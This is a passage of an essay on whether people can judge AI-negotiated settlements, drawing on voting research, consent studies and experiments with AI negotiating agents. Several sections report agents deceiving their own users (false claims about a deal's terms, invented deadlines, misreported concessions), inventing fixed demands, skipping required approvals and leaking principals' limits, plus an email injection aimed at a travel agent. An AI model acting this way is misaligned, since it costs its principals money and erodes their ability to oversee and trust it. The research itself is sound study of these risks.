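Legislators have a duty to know what they are voting on, and they are paid to do so. At about 10:30 p.m. on 12 February 2009, negotiators filed the final text of the American economic stimulus bill, which was 1,100 pages and 175,000 words long. Debate in the House of Representatives began about 13 hours later, and the bill had passed by 3 p.m. Reading it at 200 words a minute would have taken 14 and a half hours without a break.

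Curry (2011) argues in *Information Control* that this was a normal way for party leaders to run the House. The study, a dissertation that led to the book *Legislating in the Dark*, combines 30 interviews with members of Congress and their staff with data on 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008. House rules call for three days between a committee's report on a bill and the debate, but leaders often waive this requirement. In 2008 a 100-page bill on energy taxes waited two minutes. Bills on the Speaker's priority subjects waited an average of 127 hours, compared with 228 hours for other bills. When the president's party controlled the House, bills on subjects raised in the president's annual address waited 39 hours, compared with 260 for the rest.

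Leaders may hurry important bills because they are urgent, so these averages do not prove that leaders want to keep members ignorant. Stronger evidence is that the quarter of bills most likely to attract lobbyists waited 102 hours on average, while the others waited 255. Curry's explanation is that outside groups find objections and pass them on to members, so leaders give these groups less time when they are most likely to be looking. A short deadline for an AI-drafted settlement would do the same damage, because it would hamper outside analysts more than ordinary voters, few of whom would read the text anyway.

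Members who cannot study a bill turn to their party's leaders, who have far more staff. One former member Curry interviewed called this help "valid information, but one-sided", while other interviewees found it little better than talking points. Leaders could be thorough when they needed to be, as in the health care reform of 2009 and 2010, when they took their members through the bill section by section in meetings that added up to days. Most members vote with their party unless they have a reason to object, so leaders gain by hiding information that might give them one.

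More time would not solve the whole problem. The bills on the Speaker's priority subjects averaged about 36,000 words, which a member could read in three hours. But Curry argues in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* that even members who read a bill mostly lack the technical knowledge to understand what it would do.

Investment funds face a similar problem when they vote their shares, since a large fund may have to vote at thousands of companies a year. Many funds buy recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals for them. The largest have long been Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis. Shareholders approve nearly all the mergers that reach a vote, but as with treaties, that rate is hard to interpret because boards avoid submitting deals they expect to lose. Funds have one advantage over members of the House, which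 is that they pay the adviser themselves, rather than relying on one paid by the board that negotiated the merger. But when so many funds buy advice from the same two firms, one firm's mistake can change many votes.

### Voting well without reading

Voters may not need to understand a proposal if they know who supports it. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival measures to reform car insurance. The measures were complicated, the two main parties gave little guidance, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that those who knew little about the measures but knew where the insurance industry stood voted much like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed, the two groups' support differed by less than one percentage point. Support among voters who knew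 little about the measures and didn't know the industry's position differed from that of well-informed voters by about 49 points.

Well-informed voters and those who relied on the cue matched less closely than it looks. Lupia's quiz gave credit for some blank answers, so some people in the well-informed group probably knew little. Without that credit, the gap between the two groups is 3 to 8 points, depending on the measure. That is still much smaller than the gap of 11 to 36 points for voters who had neither the knowledge nor the cue.

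The quiz also asked only what each measure would provide, such as a discount for good drivers. Nobody tested whether voters could predict what would happen to premiums. Lupia's result therefore shows that a cue can substitute for knowing the terms, but not whether either group foresaw the effects.

Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, repeated the test in San Diego in 2008 with about 1,000 voters leaving the polls. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Again, voters who knew the key cue, that the electricity companies opposed the measure, voted like those who knew the facts. But neither group matched its votes to its stated views on energy any better than voters who knew neither the cue nor the facts. Most people in every group voted consistently with their views. Either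 cues matter less than Lupia thought, or this measure was simple enough that voters could manage without them.

Many people who favoured renewable energy voted against Proposition 7, far more than the number of opponents who voted for it. Burnett and colleagues see this as a "defensive no", a habit of rejecting complicated measures when in doubt, although some of these voters may have thought the measure badly designed. The habit would protect voters from a delegate that hides terms in long schedules, because the length would lose the delegate votes. It works best when refusing is safe, as it was for Greek Cypriots in 2004 but not for Turkish Cypriots.

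Other studies show limits to the optimistic result. In *Gaming Direct Democracy*, Burnett and McCubbins (2013) studied Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's endorsement of four measures on casinos and found that voters who knew about it differed little from those who did not. Sekhon, a political scientist, found that poorly informed citizens vote like well-informed ones in established democracies but not in new ones. A plausible reason is that people in established democracies have had decades to learn what each party and interest group wants. Voters on the first AI-negotiated settlements would be more like citizens of a new democracy, because nobody would know their advisers' records yet.

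### When advice deserves to be followed

A voter who follows a cue needs some reason to believe it. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004), a set of slides based on a book Lupia wrote with Mathew McCubbins, models when that belief makes sense. In the model, an adviser, who may lie, tells a voter that a proposal is better or worse than the status quo. The voter is unsure whether the adviser knows the answer and whether the two of them want the same thing.

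Suppose the adviser knows the answer and the voter has no idea, so yes and no seem equally likely to be right. An adviser who shares the voter's interests tells the truth and one with opposed interests lies, so the advice is right exactly as often as the adviser shares the voter's interests. Following it beats tossing a coin only if the chance of shared interests is above one half, which is the general condition Lupia derives. The adviser must also have some chance of knowing more than the voter.

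Outside checks can make up for an adviser's doubtful motives. If the adviser is only 30 per cent likely to share the voter's interests, the advice is worse than useless. But if somebody checks the claim half the time and gives the voter the truth instead, a voter who follows what she hears will be right in that half of cases and in 30 per cent of the rest, or 65 per cent overall. A large enough penalty for lying has a similar effect. So does requiring the adviser to spend money or effort to give advice, because that shows how much the adviser cares about the result.

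Lupia and McCubbins tested in a laboratory whether people can choose well by relying on advice instead of details. Volunteers earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser recommended heads or tails, and in some rounds earned money when the volunteer guessed wrong. Lupia reports that people could choose competently without details in a range of such experiments. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, a talk show host's opinion on building prisons influenced respondents mainly if they thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them.

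An adviser can persuade voters who believe that the adviser knows the answer and is on their side, but those voters choose well only if their belief is correct. Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), shows that without the right kinds of information, perfectly rational voters can approve the outcome they like least.

An AI delegate's recommendation does badly on most of these conditions. Its aims are hard to know. The insurance industry was a useful cue in California because everybody could guess what insurers wanted, and a driver could treat their support for a measure as a reason to vote no. A drafter's endorsement can be informative in the same way, even if it is far from independent, when voters know what the drafter wants. But voters can't tell whether to follow a delegate's recommendation or vote against it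 without knowing whether its training gave it the aims its developer intended. If its instructions are to reach a deal that voters will approve, it has a reason to recommend nearly everything it signs.

There are also few consequences for a delegate that misleads people. Union leaders who oversell a contract have to face the same members afterwards, but a delegate does not. A law could make its developer liable for false statements. That would work for claims that somebody can check soon, such as a promise that no schedule permits building in the valley, but poorly for a forecast about a river in forty years, because the developer might no longer exist by then.

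The delegate does have knowledge, and human endorsers have too little of it. Suppose the first community has a council that has looked after the valley for generations. Everyone knows what the council wants, it would lose its standing if it misled people, and it had no part in the drafting. But its members may understand schedule 14 no better than the voters do. With ordinary ballot measures, groups such as insurers and trade unions have both known interests and expert staff. If the negotiator were far more able than any human adviser, the advisers whose motives voters understand would not understand the deal. The council could hire its own AI system to examine the text, but its endorsement would then be only as reliable as that system.

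### What helps people understand

Medical researchers must obtain informed consent before enrolling anyone in a trial, so they have tested ways to improve participants' understanding for decades. One review of work from 1961 to 2006 found that only about half of participants understood that their treatment would be chosen at random, and 44 per cent understood that they could withdraw.

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, gathered 39 articles reporting randomised trials of 54 ways to improve participants' understanding. To combine results from tests with different scales, they measured each gain in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary from person to person. They were able to pool results for three kinds of aid.

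| Aid | Average gain, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Share of trials with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better consent form | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 41% |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 50% |
| Video or computer presentation | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 31% |
| Test with feedback | Not pooled | 33% |

A gain of 0.53 would lift a typical participant above about 70 per cent of those who had only the ordinary procedure. A gain of 1.73 would lift one above about 96 per cent. That would be surprisingly large for a rewritten form, and the individual trials give reasons to doubt it. In 15 of the 22 tests of better forms, participants only imagined having to decide, and eight of those tests found a significant gain. Of the seven tests connected with a real study, only one found a significant gain, and its main change was to make people opt out of the study instead of opting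 in. In another trial, researchers worked with patients to rewrite a form from college level to the level of a twelve-year-old, and average scores rose from 56 to 58 per cent.

The evidence is better for talking to somebody. Two of the four discussion trials connected with real studies found significant gains. In the largest, with 230 cancer patients, a telephone call from a specialist nurse raised scores from 66 to 83 per cent. Testing people and correcting them also looks promising, though the evidence is limited. In a trial with 100 elderly volunteers, those who repeated a quiz until they got it right, up to three times, reached 89 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others. Some of them may have learned only the quiz answers.

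It would be hard to give millions of voters the nurse's call unless a machine made it. Nishimura and colleagues found one early attempt, in which a computer character explained a consent form, but it involved only 18 people and scores rose only from 39 to 42 per cent. Their search ended in September 2010, long before chatbots that can answer almost any question about a document. A modern version might do much better, but voters would need to be sure that the delegate's developer had not supplied it.

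Better understanding does not always change decisions. None of the aids that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed reduced enrollment. But an older review of 14 studies, listed in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, found that people given more information and more time to reflect tended to consent less often. Both findings could be right if clearer wording rarely changes people's minds, while new facts and time to think change some of them. If so, a fuller account of the losses in a settlement would be more valuable than a better-written summary of the gains.

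### Twenty-four citizens and one page

Since 2010, Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has brought together about two dozen voters, chosen to reflect the state's population, to study one ballot measure for four or five days. They write a statement of their findings, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* reports an online experiment in which reading one of these statements changed what voters knew about the issue, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. The largest test, reported in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), pooled experiments on thirteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018. In these experiments, 10,872 registered voters judged factual claims about the measures, 82 in all. Voters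 who read the panel's statement knew more, and those with more faith in public deliberation gained the most. Gastil and colleagues found little sign that readers distorted the information to fit what they already believed.

Outside experiments, voters have to find the statement and choose to read it. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a set of presentation slides on the programme, reports that most Oregon voters become aware of the statements and many read them. These findings come from telephone surveys with response rates of only 4 to 9 per cent, and people who answer political surveys are probably also more likely to read voter pamphlets.

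Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, recommends such statements as a replacement for the cues voters usually follow, and they satisfy much of Lupia's model. Panellists chosen this way have roughly the same interests as other voters, had no part in writing the measure, and know more than most after several days' study. But to cover a nine-hundred-page settlement in five days, each panellist would have to read 180 pages a day and still find time to question experts and write the statement. They could divide the text into shares of about 38 pages each, but then nobody would see how a clause on page 40 changes one on page 600. The experts would also need to understand the deal, and if the best ones available were AI systems, the panel would face the same doubts as the valley's council.

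### Shorter disclosures

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that requiring shorter, clearer documents, the usual remedy when people don't read them, rarely works. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that compulsory disclosure has failed across many fields because people face too many disclosures to read and often do not want to make the decision themselves. They also argue that regulators keep simplifying the forms, but that a shorter explanation does not make a complicated choice simple.

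The evidence on loans and licences partly supports them. Before the American Truth in Lending Act required lenders to state interest rates in a standard way, about 14 per cent of families could accurately estimate the rate they were paying. Afterwards 21 per cent could, even though the rate was a single number that mattered to every borrower. Bakos and colleagues likewise doubt that making software licences easier to find would lead many more people to read them, since the shoppers in their sample could already open them with a click. But a ratification vote avoids the worst of the overload, because it may come once in a generation and the whole community can discuss it together. That advantage would shrink if AI delegates made bargaining so easy that people had to vote on a new settlement every month.

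*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a narrower disclosure. Sellers would find out what customers expect a contract to contain, and could enforce an unexpected, unfavourable term only if they put it in a standard warning box. The box would list the most important terms first and leave out those customers already expect, to keep it short.

This could suit a settlement better than a general summary. An independent body could ask a sample of members what they believed the deal contained, compare their answers with the text, and print the unwelcome surprises in a box at the top of the ballot. Members of the first community would presumably say that nobody could build in the valley, so the box would begin with schedule 14. The delegate's side would have no say over what went in, unlike with the union highlights sheets, which left out a lost pension rule. Somebody has to find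 the surprises first, so the method would miss any loss that arises only from several clauses working together.

### Effects and alternatives

Nearly all these aids help people understand the text. In the consent trials, researchers tested whether people understood what the form and the staff had told them, and the form listed risks the researchers already knew about. A patient could score 100 per cent without knowing whether the list was complete.

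To foresee a deal's effects, people need a forecast, preferably from somebody who did not write the deal. California includes one in its official voter guide. For Proposition 7, the state's Legislative Analyst warned that electricity prices were more likely to rise than fall in the short term, and that the long-term effect was unknown. Oregon's panels also consider what a measure would do. But Gastil and colleagues measured whether voters judged the claims correctly soon after reading about them, and forecasts can turn out wrong years later. If a settlement's effects depended on how an automated enforcement body behaved for decades, an honest analyst might have to list most of them as unknown.

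Showing voters what other deals they could have had is harder still. The 1998 review of consent studies found that people who received more information were more aware of alternative treatments. But those treatments exist no matter who writes the consent form, while the alternatives to a deal depend on what the other side would have signed. Californian voters in 1988 had unusual help because five competing drafts were on the same ballot, and a driver who knew what the insurers wanted could use that to choose among them. Delegates could be required to bring home two or three texts that both sides had already agreed to sign, which would give voters and their trusted endorsers something to compare, though the delegates would still choose which texts to bring.

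## AI agents bargaining for people: what the people notice and are told

People who vote on a real settlement never learn what a different delegate would have negotiated, because the negotiation happens only once. An experimenter can run the same negotiation several times with different delegates and compare the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with real goods in its San Francisco office.

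### The same market, four times

In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. For a week, Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them, never going back to them for advice or approval. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

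Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller, weaker model. Participants did not know which model they had or which market was the real one until they had answered a survey.

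The stronger agents got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical sale. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

The owners did not notice a difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favored neither side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic also showed people what they had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

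The ranking is weak evidence on its own. With only 28 people, the true share who prefer the stronger agent's results could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. People may also rank a weaker agent's results higher because they like those goods better, even at worse prices. The fairness ratings are better evidence because they concern the terms of each deal, although colleagues may call a deal "fair" without thinking they got the best possible price.

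These deals isolate one part of the comprehension gap, not knowing what else the delegate could have obtained. Anyone can understand "one folding bike, $38" and foresee what will happen next. The only thing the seller didn't know was that the buyer would have paid $65. Even in a market this simple, where people knew their own possessions and had named their own prices, they did not notice a loss of that size.

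Project Deal had no sign-off step, so it does not show which deals people would have approved. Owners would probably have signed the deals they rated as fair, but a sign-off would have caught other mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would have recognized the duplicate, but that kind of fact doesn't come up in a ten-minute interview.

Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker agent either. Some owners told Claude to bargain hard, and others asked it to be nice to their colleagues. Those who wanted hard bargaining sold their goods for about $6 more, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with, and they paid no less for what they bought. With 69 people, Anthropic could have missed a modest effect. Still, a community with a weaker agent than its neighbours should not count on tougher instructions to make up the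 difference.

### What agents tell the people they work for

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested agents whose users did have to approve each deal. In their test, PRESENT, agents play the same bargaining game with and without a user. Its 11,200 runs cover seven games and eight models from four developers. In some games the agents settle a single price, such as the price of a bicycle, and in others they divide several goods between two people. Another language model played the users, with preferences fixed in advance so the researchers could score every result.

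The user gives the agent instructions. The agent then bargains, and may come back with questions. When it accepts an offer, the software shows the user the recorded terms along with the agent's own account, and the user approves or refuses. If the user refuses, the agents keep bargaining. The user never sees the conversation between the two agents. The comparison runs have no user, and the agent works from a written description of what its side wants.

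Pan and colleagues also varied how much the user took part:

| User | Change in payout compared with no user | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its own user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Gives instructions at the start, then stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Gives only stock replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% (no significant change) | 8.6% |

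What users told their agents seems to have produced the gain, and the power to refuse added little. When Pan and colleagues removed the approval step for four of the models, the gain from having a user barely moved, from 24.0 per cent to 22.5 per cent. (Both figures come from a subset of the models and games, so they are not comparable with the 13.7 per cent in the table.)

The gain also depended on the kind of deal. It was large in the games about a single price or sum of money, where users made their agents open higher or concede more slowly. In any deal reached in those games, one side's gain is the other's loss. The other side had no user in these runs, and if both sides had engaged users, some of the gain would presumably cancel out. Having a user made no significant difference in the two games where the sides valued several goods differently and could both benefit from a good exchange.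 Those two games most resemble the moral trades that make AI-negotiated settlements attractive.

The 14.3 per cent figure covers agents that misreported the state of the talks, claimed to have done things they had not done, or put false time pressure on their users. One agent said it would finalise a deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no such limit. The rate ranged from 1.6 per cent of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are approximate, because a separate language model identified the cases from the transcripts, and it agreed well, though not perfectly, with a researcher's hand labels for 20 negotiations.

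Two of the published transcripts show what an approval step can and cannot catch. In the first, two players were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The other side offered the user both hats and kept everything else. The agent told its user that the offer also included the ball, and the user told it to accept. At the approval step, the software displayed the recorded terms, which did not include the ball. The agent's private reasoning shows that it had noticed its mistake by then, but it told the user that the system was asking about a different allocation. The user compared the terms with what it had agreed to and refused.

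In the second transcript, the players were splitting $100. The user told its agent to offer the other side $42, and to accept the standing demand of $43 only if the other side would not come down. The agent said it would, but it accepted $43 without offering $42 and reported that the other side had "held firm". This time the recorded terms were accurate, and the user approved them. The other side's private messages show that its user had been ready to settle for $41.

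The recorded terms exposed a false statement about what the deal contained, but they could not expose one about what the other side had refused. A ballot has the same weakness. In the territory case, members could, at least in principle, read schedule 14 to check a claim that the text protects the valley. But if the delegate told them that the neighbours would never give up the upstream watershed, they could not check that anywhere in the nine hundred pages.

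Publishing the negotiations did little to protect users when Pan and colleagues tried it with the same four models. The agents misled or pressured users in 13.9 per cent of games when users could read the whole exchange between the agents, and in 13.4 per cent when they could not. Payouts hardly changed either. These users were language models, which can easily read a long transcript, so human voters would probably get less out of one.

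Removing the approval step cut the rate at which agents misled or pressured users from 13.4 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Pan and colleagues suggest that agents report on the deal mostly when they seek approval, so removing that step gives them fewer occasions to report falsely. This is not an argument against asking for approval, but a ratification vote creates a need for an explanation, which usually comes from the agent that negotiated the deal.

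The false reports do not appear to be strategic. Agents that misled their users did not get better or worse deals, and Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour as a failure that brings no advantage. If deals are equally good either way, a ratifier cannot tell from a deal's quality whether the delegate described it truthfully.

Agents also misrepresented their users to the other side. In 17.4 per cent of games with a user, they presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand, compared with 2.9 per cent of games without a user. One user described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter line, but the agent then called the target "non-negotiable". American negotiators in the Panama Canal talks also cited a fixed limit, the need for 67 senators' votes, but that limit was real. An invented limit could prevent a deal that the principals would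 have welcomed, and they would see only that the talks had failed.

### What an approval comes too late to undo

An agent can also commit its principal without asking. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests for this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark based on the duties that American law places on human agents: loyalty, staying within their authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. Failures in the first three count as breaches in the main score.

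The AI agents bargain over refunds, medical bills, deposits and private sales against a scripted opponent. A simulated principal sets two thresholds. For example, it might let the agent accept any refund of $200 or more, require it to ask first about offers between $150 and $200, and forbid anything lower. In 30 per cent of the situations, the principal tightens its limit partway through.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, through 1,435 scenarios each. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48 per cent breached at least one of the three duties. The rate was 18 per cent for the best model and 96 per cent for the worst. Depending on the model, the agent skipped a required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of all negotiations, either by accepting an offer it should have asked about or by handing over a protected document. The task was feasible, since a simple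 program with hand-written rules got 92 per cent of the scenarios entirely right, though Liu wrote those rules knowing how the scenarios were built. The best language model got 75 per cent entirely right.

In Liu's test on one model, code that blocked binding steps without permission removed nearly all of the unauthorised agreements. A ratification vote has the same effect. It would also catch some agreements that met only the principal's earlier limit, because the principal knows the current limit even when the agent has lost track of it. Agreements that met only the earlier limit made up 13 per cent of those reached after a change.

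The code could not stop agents from giving away secrets. The share of negotiations in which models told the other side their principal's limit ranged from 2 to 80 per cent. In one negotiation, an internet company offered a credit of $140. The client's agent replied that she would settle for $165, but added that she would file a complaint if she did not get at least $145. The company settled at $145.

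Once the scripted opponent learns the limit, it always offers exactly that amount. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the rule-based program's messages, the program's gains fell from 70 per cent of the best achievable result to nothing. This is the worst case, because Liu made the opponent harsher than real AI negotiators, which often fail to use a limit they have learned. A script also determines what counts as a disclosure, and Liu did not check its classifications by hand.

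If the internet customer had been asked to approve $145, she would have had good reason to accept, because the offer met her own minimum. The loss had already happened in the conversation. In the earlier example of the valley community, whose voters would accept 30 units of water, a delegate that revealed this figure would return with an offer of about 30. The community could refuse the offer, but the neighbours would still know the figure.

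Nor would frequent approvals during the talks be a simple remedy. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission.

### More issues than people can weigh

Project Deal's agreements mostly came down to a price, while a settlement combines hundreds of issues that affect one another. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, studied how people cope as the number of issues grows. They asked 32 people to negotiate a lease with GPT-4, which played the landlord. Each person bargained over one, three, five and seven issues, such as which utilities the rent would cover. Every issue had seven options, each worth a different number of points to the tenant than to the landlord, and each side saw only its own points.

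The tenants scored about as well with three issues as with one, but their share of the possible points fell sharply at five issues and again at seven. This may be because the number of possible packages rises from 343 with three issues to 16,807 with five and 823,543 with seven.

Splitting the difference on an issue can give the two sides fewer points in total than another option would. On utilities, the tenant's favourite option was worth 110 points to the tenant and 20 to the landlord, while the landlord's favourite was worth 5 to the tenant and 95 to the landlord. The middle option gave them 120 points in total, but another, close to the tenant's end, gave them 135. To find such options on every issue, a tenant has to work out the landlord's priorities from its offers and remember them all.

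The tenants noticed that they were struggling, and grew less confident that they had got the best possible outcome as the number of issues increased. In Project Deal, by contrast, owners with weaker agents felt no less fairly treated than other owners. One possible reason is that the tenants had bargained for themselves and felt the other side resist. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, delegation would remove one of the few signs people have that a negotiation is going badly.

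Parmar and Silpasuwanchai then gave the tenants a display that estimated which deals were still possible. A grid showed every option on every issue and coloured in those that were good for the tenant and that the landlord seemed likely to accept, judging by its offers so far. A bar underneath showed how far the range of likely deals had narrowed and which side it favoured. With the display, tenants did not score significantly worse with seven issues than with one, and the two sides together earned more. Everyone did the unaided tasks first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

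A ratification vote could use something similar. An independent body could use the record of offers to show voters which other packages the neighbours had seemed willing to sign. Of the aids tested so far, this would most directly show voters what else was available, although the tenants used it while they were bargaining and could still act on it. Its estimates would depend on how good the offers were, and two AI delegates who knew that voters would see the record could make some offers for show. Nobody has tried the display in negotiations over more than seven issues.

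### People who overrule better offers

People can also err by distrusting a good proposal. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips whose value varied from player to player, so some trades could benefit both sides. The players took turns proposing trades, with 60 seconds per turn.

Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested a move the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also choose to act alone. The same system, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three. In simulations, groups made up entirely of these agents captured 59.5 per cent of the possible gains from trade, while groups of people in an earlier study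 had captured 53.7 per cent.

When players were asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44 per cent picked the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, and the rest wanted none. Several of those who picked the adviser said it left them in control. But only groups with access to the delegate did noticeably better than groups without AI, capturing about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains. That result is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons.

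Judging by the records of individual trades, the adviser helped so little because players often changed or ignored its proposals and fell back on cautious exchanges such as one chip for one chip. When players did use its proposals, the trades created about 20 per cent more value than trades the players devised alone.

Wary players were behaving reasonably given what they knew. The AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that it was better at the game than most people. Voters with two weeks would have more time to think, but they too would have trouble telling whether an unusual offer was clever or bad.

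The best moral trades often look lopsided. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, one group takes a single galaxy, the other takes all the rest, and both are delighted. Voters who insist on a roughly equal split have some protection against a delegate that gets them too little, but they would also reject a trade like this one. An up-or-down vote prevents them from amending the deal into something worse, but they can still reject it.

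### How far small experiments carry

Most of these bargains were over items worth about $12 or points in a game. People voting on a permanent division of their land would examine the terms much more closely, hire lawyers and argue with one another for weeks, which should close some of the gap. But voters on the first settlements would have no similar settlements to compare theirs with, whereas anyone selling a bicycle can look up what similar bicycles cost.

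The simulated users in the two benchmarks are probably better than people at some parts of ratifying, because they know exactly what every outcome is worth to them, read the recorded terms each time, and do not get bored. The user who spotted the missing ball might have been less alert on the fortieth page of a real contract. But simulated users have no neighbours who can read a draft and warn them about problems.

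None of the studies tested agents as capable as those that would presumably negotiate a large settlement. Project Deal used Anthropic's best model at the time, but the rental study used GPT-4, and Zhu and colleagues chose a fast model because a stronger one took more than 40 seconds to answer. Pan and colleagues tested several capable models as negotiators, but not the strongest in the GPT-5.6 family. Liu left out the leading commercial models.

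Better agents may well make fewer of the mistakes found here. In PRESENT, Claude Sonnet 5 misled or pressured its user in 16 per cent of games, against 50 per cent for the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. I expect plain errors like the missing ball to become rare. But the judge looked for statements that contradicted the transcript or left out an important alternative. A very capable agent that wanted approval could get it by choosing which true things to emphasise, as the adviser does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, and this kind of test might not detect it.

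The price differences are harder to extrapolate. Project Deal compared two models from one company, and the prices they negotiated differed by a couple of dollars an item. Liu notes that a second Anthropic pilot, Project Swap, also found that model quality affected prices, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke. Nobody knows how the difference grows when one side's agent is much more capable than the other's, or whether people who did not notice a gap of a fifth of the value would notice a gap of half.

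### Terms a machine can check

If people cannot rely on an agent's account of a deal, they might instead demand terms that do not depend on trusting the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to write and enforce such terms. The two parties write their agreement in a formal language, as precise statements about what must remain true while an agent carries it out. The agent works inside a secure program, called the Airlock, that controls its access to money, documents and other services. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

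In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires a hotel rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed and the program blocks it. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the program also blocks that. The program does not need to detect the greed or the fraud, because the required proof is missing in both cases.

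Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold whatever the agent intends, provided that the checker, the secure program and the descriptions of outside services are sound. The agent must find each proof, which is harder than the program's task of checking it. In the territory case, the automated body that enforces the division would have to prove that each release of water left every household with at least what it has today.

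The guarantee covers only the terms written in the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. Similarly, a formal rule against building in the valley would permit a reservoir upstream that leaves the valley dry. A party can also propose valid clauses that subtly favour itself, which is why Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must assess the final agreement as a whole.

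Some terms, such as whether a hotel suits a family, can't be written in formal language. When the parties sign, they choose an "expert" to judge these terms, which might be a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and its verdict counts as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a hotel's description to win a good rating. A settlement that promised to preserve the valley's sacred character would face the same problem for as long as it lasted, and one model's interpretation of the evidence would determine what "sacred" required.

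To help people understand what they are signing, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest AI systems called formalizers. A formalizer would draft clauses from the parties' wishes, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that the clauses allow but nobody wants, such as the trip with mismatched dates. For the valley, it could show members how low the river could get under the settlement. Most people could judge that far more easily than nine hundred pages, and it might make good ballot material if somebody other than the delegate's developer ran the search. But the idea is untested, and the search can find only harms that somebody has thought to include in the model of the world.

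Even a perfect formalizer would check only the contract it is given. A clause that guarantees the valley 30 units of water is just as provable and enforceable even if the neighbours would have agreed to 60.

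## Whether people can judge work they could not have produced

Software developers already approve the work of AI agents many times a day. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs for its user, asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. This is ratification on a small scale, since the agent drafts the action and the user accepts or refuses it.

### Approving an agent's requests

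Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle such requests, cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests, and Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands. Testing whether people review requests therefore requires inserting a harmful one and counting the refusals. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command for 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when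 the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

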